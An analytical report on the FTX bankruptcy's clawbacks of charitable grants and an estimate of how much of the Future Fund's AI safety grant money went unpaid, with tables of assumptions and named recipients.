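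A "preference" claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. The estate has to show that the company was insolvent, that it was paying a debt it already owed, and that the recipient got more than it would have received in a liquidation. For example, a supplier might be paid in October for goods delivered in July, while other suppliers get nothing. Recipients can defend against the claim by showing that the payment was normal and on the usual terms.

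A grant may not fit this description. An instalment due under a binding agreement may count as a debt, but a gift FTX had no obligation to make would not. The payment also has to come from a bankrupt company, so the estate would have had more trouble recovering a grant paid from FTX Philanthropy's own account than one paid from North Dimension.

A "fraudulent transfer" claim can cover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing under federal law, and often earlier ones under state law. Despite the name, the claim doesn't require any wrongdoing by the recipient. One version requires proof that the company meant to cheat its creditors. The other requires only that the company was insolvent, or became insolvent because of the payment, and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

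The second version is a serious problem for charities because a donor usually gets little of financial value in return for a donation. Commenters on the EA Forum suggested the weak defence that the grants had improved FTX's reputation. A grantee's research may be valuable to the world, but it gives the company no money that customers could recover.

People who received FTX's money through another recipient have more protection. The estate cannot recover the money from them if they gave value for it in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be challenged. A researcher paid by an FTX-funded charity could argue that their work was value, but someone who received a scholarship from the same charity would find that harder to argue.

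GiveWell, which recommends charities, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another organisation, the New Venture Fund, and later chose to settle with the estate. It had directed the money to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less their costs. In May 2024, GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds, which ensured that the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the money.

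### The 11 August cutoff

The 11 August cutoff McAleese used seems to come from *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (Molly, 2022), a widely read guide published within days of the bankruptcy. The guide said the estate would "probably ask" for money that people had received on or after approximately 11 August. The date exactly 90 days before the filing was 13 August.

The same post warned that claims for fraudulent transfers could go back two years, so grants made before the August date were also at risk, though the estate would have to use a different legal argument to recover them. Recipients of later grants could still dispute the claim or negotiate, and no rule required anyone to return the money automatically.

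Effective Ventures repaid all the money it had received in 2022. GiveWell had passed on its money three months before the cutoff. The estate's lawsuit over Lightcone's funding included a payment from 3 March.

The mistake also affects estimates of the unpaid money, because grants approved in late August, September and October count toward total commitments whether or not the estate could have recovered them.

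### Lawsuits and later recoveries

By 2024 FTX's finances looked much better, and some lawyers thought the remaining clawbacks might disappear. *FTX expects to return all customer money* (2024), a forum post quoting press coverage, includes a comment by the bankruptcy lawyer Eric Monzo that "in theory, clawbacks may go away". If all creditors were repaid in full, taking money from charities would serve little purpose, and it might be harder to argue that FTX was insolvent when it made the grants.

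In May 2024 the FTX estate sued a non-profit in Berkeley, California, for about $5 million (Lever (2024), *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). This was evidently the suit over Lightcone's funding. Lightcone said it had earlier offered the estate more than the grant money it had not spent or legally committed when FTX collapsed, and that the estate had rejected the offer without making a counter-offer. In July the non-profit asked the court to throw out the case, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever (2024), *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

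The estate also sued Goodly Labs, the non-profit behind the Public Editor Project. Goodly also moved to dismiss its case, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The $500,000 that Goodly received matches the Future Fund's regrant to Public Editor, so that regrant probably also arrived in full.

Other organisations settled. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on risks to humanity's survival, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds. In October 2024 the estate agreed to settle with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Evolve Bank for about $21 million. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) put Evolve's part at $12.77 million, so the charity's part was about $8 million. Together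 with GiveWell's $625,000 and Cleary's $70 million, that makes nearly $79 million recovered from non-profits by the end of 2024. The true amount is probably higher, since many small settlements would have attracted no press coverage.

According to Molly (2025), in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate had until November 2024 to sue grantees in US courts and had apparently not extended the deadline. It could still pursue grantees it had already sued or who had signed an agreement to extend the time limit. A letter demanding repayment did not give the estate more time to sue. A grantee in New Zealand commented that courts outside the United States might allow longer (six years in New Zealand), but thought the estate was unlikely to pursue a small grant there.

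There is no known total for charitable recoveries in 2025 or 2026. The largest relevant development was that the estate dropped lawsuits against six political organisations over about $28.75 million in donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). None of that was grant money, so it doesn't change the total that charities returned or the amount that the Future Fund left unpaid.

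### Whether unpaid grantees had a claim

People who never received their grants had to prove that FTX owed them money. According to Molly's 2022 post, a grantee with a binding agreement might qualify as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone with a valid claim but no particular asset backing it.

Unpaid grantees had to show that their agreements were binding, which was difficult because US courts generally don't enforce a simple promise to make a gift. A grantee would have a stronger case with a signed contract that required specific work, or with proof of having reasonably relied on the promise, for example by turning down a job. An approval email to someone who had not yet started work would probably not be enough. The Future Fund's grants must have included many situations between these extremes, so the unpaid grantees probably didn't all have the same rights.

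A strong contract could also work against a grantee who had already received part of the money. If FTX clearly owed each instalment, the estate could more easily treat the recent ones as payments of existing debts and try to recover them as preferences.

Two later rulings involved claims connected to FTX's giving, though neither came from an unpaid grantee. In August 2025 a judge rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 over funds donated to FTX's charity (Geoghegan, 2025, *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11*). In January 2026 the court ruled in favour of Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee who wanted $650,000 of bonus pay to go to 1Day Sooner.

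The estate's successor, the FTX Recovery Trust, appealed the second ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The trust also faced sanctions, and the judge said its efforts had harmed everyone involved (Sullivan, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, 2026). The charity's victory rested on an employee's claim to a bonus, so a grantee waiting for money for future research would have had a harder case.

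A successful claim could have been worth a great deal. In November 2022, Molly thought it was unclear whether unsecured creditors would get anything. But by May 2024 the estate had recovered as much as $16.3 billion, owed customers about $11 billion, and expected to repay claims with interest, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). The estate had also said it aimed to pay general unsecured creditors in full. No unpaid Future Fund grantee is known to have benefited from this.

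One likely reason is that many grantees had no agreement with a bankrupt company. At least one grant agreement named FTX Philanthropy, Inc., so that grantee would normally have had to seek the money from FTX Philanthropy itself. The foundation had $10.9 million in cash, about 12% of the $90 million that Bloomberg's source said was unpaid, and the estate was also suing it.

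## Estimating the AI safety shortfall

The Future Fund probably left between $6 million and $22 million of AI safety grants unpaid, and an amount near the middle of that range is more likely than either end. The estimate depends on how much the fund had committed, how much of that money it had paid, and how much was for AI safety.

### The basic calculation

The fund's website gave a total of $160 million in September 2022, and the unnamed source quoted by Bloomberg News said that about $90 million would never be paid:

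**$160 million committed − $90 million unpaid = $70 million paid**

On these figures, $90 million of the $160 million, or 56%, went unpaid. AI made up 15% of the fund's grants in June, and the same share of the unpaid money would be about $14 million. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for AI safety is 20% of the $160 million, and that share of the unpaid money would be $18 million.

Every step involves an assumption.

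| Step | Figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Total committed | $160M | The September total included regrants, and the fund approved little afterwards |
| Total unpaid | $90M | The unnamed source counted the same grants as the website |
| AI share, lower | 15% | The share did not change after June |
| AI share, higher | 20% | McAleese's $32M and the fund's $160M cover the same period |
| AI money unpaid | $14M to $18M | The fund paid the same proportion of its AI grants as of its other grants |

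The first assumption is doubtful, since the fund probably approved more grants in September and October. Suppose its commitments had grown to $200 million by November. If the $90 million covered all of them, the fund would have paid $110 million and left 45% unpaid. If AI's share stayed at 20%, the AI estimate would still be $18 million.

The total does matter if it was already higher in September, because McAleese's $32 million would then be a smaller share of it. ChainCatcher put commitments at $210 million on the same date that the website gave $160 million. The table keeps the AI money fixed at $32 million and the unpaid money at $90 million. The FTX Foundation said in October that it had given $90 million through the fund, and the $180 million row applies if that money had already been paid.

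| Total committed | Total paid | Share unpaid | AI share | AI money unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160M | $70M | 56% | 20% | $18M |
| $180M | $90M | 50% | 18% | $16M |
| $200M | $110M | 45% | 16% | $14M |
| $210M | $120M | 43% | 15% | $14M |

Someone who accepts both McAleese's estimate and ChainCatcher's total should therefore use 15%, even without relying on the June figures.

### Checking the $70 million against known payments

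Three organisations account for about $34.5 million of the $70 million, if all of that money came from the Future Fund. The two Effective Ventures charities repaid $26,786,503, which *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) describes as everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million, and the Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million.

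Some of the Effective Ventures money may have come from elsewhere in FTX, since Robinson's total does not separate the Future Fund from the company or the rest of the foundation. This is more likely because the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy were the two main recipients of the money that went to the US charity, even though the Centre never received its $13.9 million grant. About $18.5 million of the US charity's money remains after subtracting the amounts for the Atlas Fellowship, the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. If Longview received its $15 million in full, up to $3.5 million was left for the Centre, and that money must have come from a different grant.

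Smaller payments bring the total to about $41 million. Lightcone received about $4 million, Goodly Labs $500,000 and the University of Toronto $492,119. 1Day Sooner received $375,000, although Service attributed that money to the Future Fund and the FTX Foundation together. The rest went to Rational Animations, Brian Christian, AI Safety Camp, Western University, the Topos Institute and the anonymous student who spoke to Howcroft.

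The known payments total well under $70 million, so the basic calculation passes a weak test. If they had come to $100 million, either the $160 million or the $90 million figure would have been wrong.

A stricter test is to compare the known payments with the known losses. The four unpaid recipients in Bloomberg's article were due about $14.6 million and Redwood Research was due $6.6 million, for a total loss of about $21 million. Together with the known payments, this makes about $62 million in grants with known outcomes, of which 34% went unpaid.

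If the fund committed $160 million, the outcome of $98 million of it is unknown. About $69 million of that $98 million must have gone unpaid for the unpaid total to reach $90 million. That is a rate of 70%, twice the rate among grants with known outcomes. If the fund committed $210 million, the rate among grants with unknown outcomes would be 47%, which is easier to believe.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because lawsuits and settlements have made paid grants easier to find. It also depends heavily on the Effective Ventures money. If only half of that money came from the Future Fund, 43% of the known money went unpaid, and the rate for the unknown grants would need to be 62% with a $160 million total. The gap is smaller but remains. This is a modest reason to prefer the higher total, and an AI estimate closer to $14 million than to $18 million.

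### If the fund paid AI grants at a different rate

There is no direct evidence that the fund paid AI grants at its average rate, so the next table does not assume this. It uses $20 million for AI commitments up to mid-June, McAleese's $32 million for commitments up to August, and the midpoint of the two.

| AI money committed | 30% unpaid | 50% unpaid | 70% unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | $6M | $10M | $14M |
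| $26M | $8M | $13M | $18M |
| $32M | $10M | $16M | $22M |

The 30% and 70% limits are a judgment. The rate for the whole fund was probably between 43% and 56%, and the wider limits allow for AI grants having done considerably better or worse. The bottom row is the most realistic because the fund kept approving AI grants after June. The unpaid total could be as low as $6 million only if the fund approved almost no AI grants over the summer and paid most of the earlier ones.

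The size of the grants suggests that AI recipients received a somewhat larger share of their money than average. In the FTX Future Fund's June update, the average AI grant was about half the size of the overall average, and more than half of the AI money came through regrantors. Four regrants outside AI safety, worth $1.2 million in total, are known or likely to have arrived in full. Large grants could also go out quickly, as the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million did, but the two biggest known losses were both grants of more than $6 million.

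Paying in instalments probably left little money outstanding on the smaller AI grants. Ray's two examples of direct payments, for $300,000 and $400,000, were each a single transfer. Only three AI grants on the July copy of the fund's lists, worth $1.3 million in total, clearly ran for more than a year. Even if the fund paid all three in yearly instalments and had sent only a third of the money, it still owed less than $900,000. The big grants are harder to judge. Those to Ought, Cornell and UC Berkeley totalled $7.9 million, so if the fund had paid half, almost $4 million would have been outstanding.

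Timing, however, may have increased the share of AI money that went unpaid. Recent grants had less time to be paid, though FTX was still paying Lightcone in October. On McAleese's figures, the fund approved about 38% of its AI money after mid-June. The share for the whole fund was about 18% if the September total was $160 million and 37% if it was $210 million, so AI grants were unusually recent only if the lower total is right.

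AI grants probably went unpaid at a slightly lower rate than average. If the fund left 40% to 50% of $32 million unpaid, the shortfall was about $13 million to $16 million.

### Testing the range against named recipients

As another test, the table sorts the $32 million by recipient. It uses the middle definition of AI safety and leaves out Lightcone. The last row is what remains after the named grants.

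| Recipient | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5M | Paid |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | Paid |
| Long-Term Future Fund, amount in the US settlement | $0.75M | Paid |
| Brian Christian | $0.3M | Paid |
| AI Safety Camp | $0.26M | Probably paid |
| Redwood Research | $6.6M | Apparently unpaid |
| Ought | $5M | Unknown |
| Long-Term Future Fund, rest of the $3.9M grant | $3.15M | Unknown |
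| Cornell and UC Berkeley | $2.9M | Unknown |
| All other AI safety grants | $5.3M | Unknown |

The fund paid about $9 million and apparently did not pay $6.6 million, and the outcome is unknown for the other $16.3 million. The shortfall was therefore between $6.6 million, if the fund paid all the grants with unknown outcomes, and about $23 million, if it paid none of them. This is close to the range of $6 million to $22 million, but both calculations use McAleese's estimate, so they are only partly independent.

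Neither limit is likely. The lowest figure is right only if Redwood was the only AI safety group that lost anything. The highest is right only if Ought, Cornell, Berkeley and dozens of smaller recipients all received nothing, even though the fund paid several other regrants in full. The shortfall was $12 million if a third of the money whose payment status is unknown went unpaid, and $15 million if half did.

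The main weakness of this test is that McAleese's $32 million estimate may not include all the grants in the table. The totals nearly match if the Center for AI Safety received the unnamed staff-led AI grant. The middle count, the unlisted June grants and the Long-Term Future Fund come to about $24 million, and adding Redwood and the Alignment Research Center gives $31.5 million. The match could be a coincidence, especially since McAleese worked from published lists that may not have included Redwood.

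If the fund approved Redwood's grant too late for McAleese to count it, total AI commitments were about $39 million, and the shortfall was about $18 million if half of the unknown money went unpaid. If McAleese's figure also left out the Center for AI Safety, commitments were about $45 million and the shortfall, on the same assumption, was about $21 million. These possibilities are the best reason to keep the upper part of the range.

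The evidence about Redwood comes from outside critics and could also be wrong. If no such grant existed and McAleese's $32 million consisted of other grants, the outcome would be unknown for about $23 million. Under the same assumptions about the unknown grants, the shortfall would then be roughly $8 million to $11 million. Confirmation from Redwood would therefore be more useful than information about any other single recipient, except perhaps Ought.

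### A broader definition of AI safety

The broad definition also counts a quarter of the $34 million the fund had approved for effective altruism by June. This adds $8.5 million, raising AI safety commitments to between $28.5 million and $40.5 million. If 30% to 70% of that went unpaid, the shortfall would be about $9 million to $28 million.

The lower end should be slightly higher because the Centre for Effective Altruism never received its $13.9 million grant. A quarter of that grant is $3.5 million, and adding Redwood's grant brings the total to $10 million. The broad range is therefore about **$10 million to $28 million**.

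There is a small risk of double counting, because the fund may have filed its grant to the Long-Term Future Fund under effective altruism in June, while McAleese may have counted it as AI safety. A quarter of that grant is less than $1 million, so the overlap would hardly affect the result.

### Money that arrived and later went back

The shortfall does not include the roughly $2 million that AI safety groups are known to have received and then returned. The Alignment Research Center returned $1.25 million, minus its expenses, and the Long-Term Future Fund's part of the Effective Ventures settlement was another $750,000.

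The Long-Term Future Fund may not have lost anything when Effective Ventures settled. Someone replying to Habryka's post about the settlement wrote that Effective Ventures had already secured the money and that none of its projects would need to contribute more.

The true total could be much higher. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative said it had returned all its FTX funds but did not give an amount. The July copy lists a $100,000 grant to the group and a $155,000 grant for a machine learning competition it was to run. If AI Safety Camp, the Center for AI Safety and Lightcone also returned everything they had received, the total would be about $13 million, but there is no confirmation that any of the three did.

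The calculation should also exclude funding that people had only hoped for, including the roughly $24 million that regrantors might have given to AI from their unused budgets. Some people in effective altruism put the loss of expected future giving, for all causes, at several hundred million dollars a year. Those amounts may better reflect how the collapse affected the field's plans, but the fund had not promised the money to anyone.

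### What causes the uncertainty

The table ranks six causes of uncertainty by how much each could change the estimate. The amounts overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total uncertainty.

| Cause | Comparison | Change in the AI shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No published record of payments | 30% or 70% of $32M unpaid | $13M |
| Definition of AI safety | Narrow or broad, with half unpaid | $11M to $12M |
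| Grants approved after 1 September | None, or $40M with none of it paid | $6M to $8M |
| Reliance on an unnamed source | $60M or $90M unpaid, with a 20% AI share | $6M |
| Regrants missing from the public list | All paid or all unpaid | $2.5M |
| Declined grants | Included in or removed from the $90M | $1M to $2M |

**Payments.** Matching the estate's spreadsheet of donations with the fund's internal list of approved grants would settle most of the first problem. One company's accounts would not be enough. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), the docket for the lawsuit over Lightcone's funding, lists five FTX companies as plaintiffs, including Alameda and North Dimension, and the FTX Foundation as a defendant. The estate's list leaves out grants to individuals, so a complete total would also require the foundation's own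 bank records.

Recipients could fill some of the gaps without the estate's help. Ought's accounts could show whether its $5 million was paid. UC Berkeley is a public university, so a public records request might show whether its $1.4 million arrived. Howcroft found that the fund's website listed at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and their research offices should know what they received.

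The applications that stranded grantees sent to Open Philanthropy would also help, though they would need checking. One applicant asked whether the "total grant amount" on the form meant the sum requested or the sum promised, and was unsure whether money "committed but not received yet" meant money the fund had promised but not paid or money the applicant had committed to spend. If applicants interpreted the questions differently, their answers could not simply be added up.

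The estimate depends on how AI safety is defined. The narrow count on the July copy is $9.7 million, or $17.6 million with Redwood and the Alignment Research Center added. The broad definition gives as much as $40.5 million. If half the money went unpaid, the shortfall would be about $9 million using the $17.6 million count and $20 million using the broad definition. The fund's complete grant descriptions would show what each project planned to do, but people could still disagree about whether training students or building a research assistant counts as AI safety, so some of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect financial records.

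**Grants after 1 September.** The $40 million in the table is the growth needed to take commitments from $160 million to $200 million. At an AI share of 15% to 20%, $6 million to $8 million of it would be for AI safety. That money would add to the shortfall only if Bloomberg's source had left those grants out of the $90 million. The fund's dated log of final signoffs would show how much it approved in those last ten weeks.

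The $60 million in the table allows for the possibility that the unnamed source's $90 million included the $30 million that Goodly Labs had only hoped to receive. An error that large is unlikely, but a smaller one of the same kind would be hard to notice. The best evidence would be the document or calculation behind the $90 million. If it divided the unpaid grants by cause, the estimate would also no longer need assumptions about AI's share and payment rate.

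The 39 or so AI regrants missing from the July copy were worth about $2.5 million. The forms regrantors submitted would identify the recipients, and the fund's payment instructions would show which ones it had tried to pay. Open Philanthropy's $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans also suggests the amounts were small, though it does not cover everyone who lost a regrant.

If the unnamed source counted the grants that MITRE and Our World in Data turned down, removing them would lower the AI estimate by $1.2 million to $1.6 million, assuming an AI share of 15% to 20%. Signed grant agreements would show which offers recipients had accepted, and so whether any AI safety group had declined one without announcing it.
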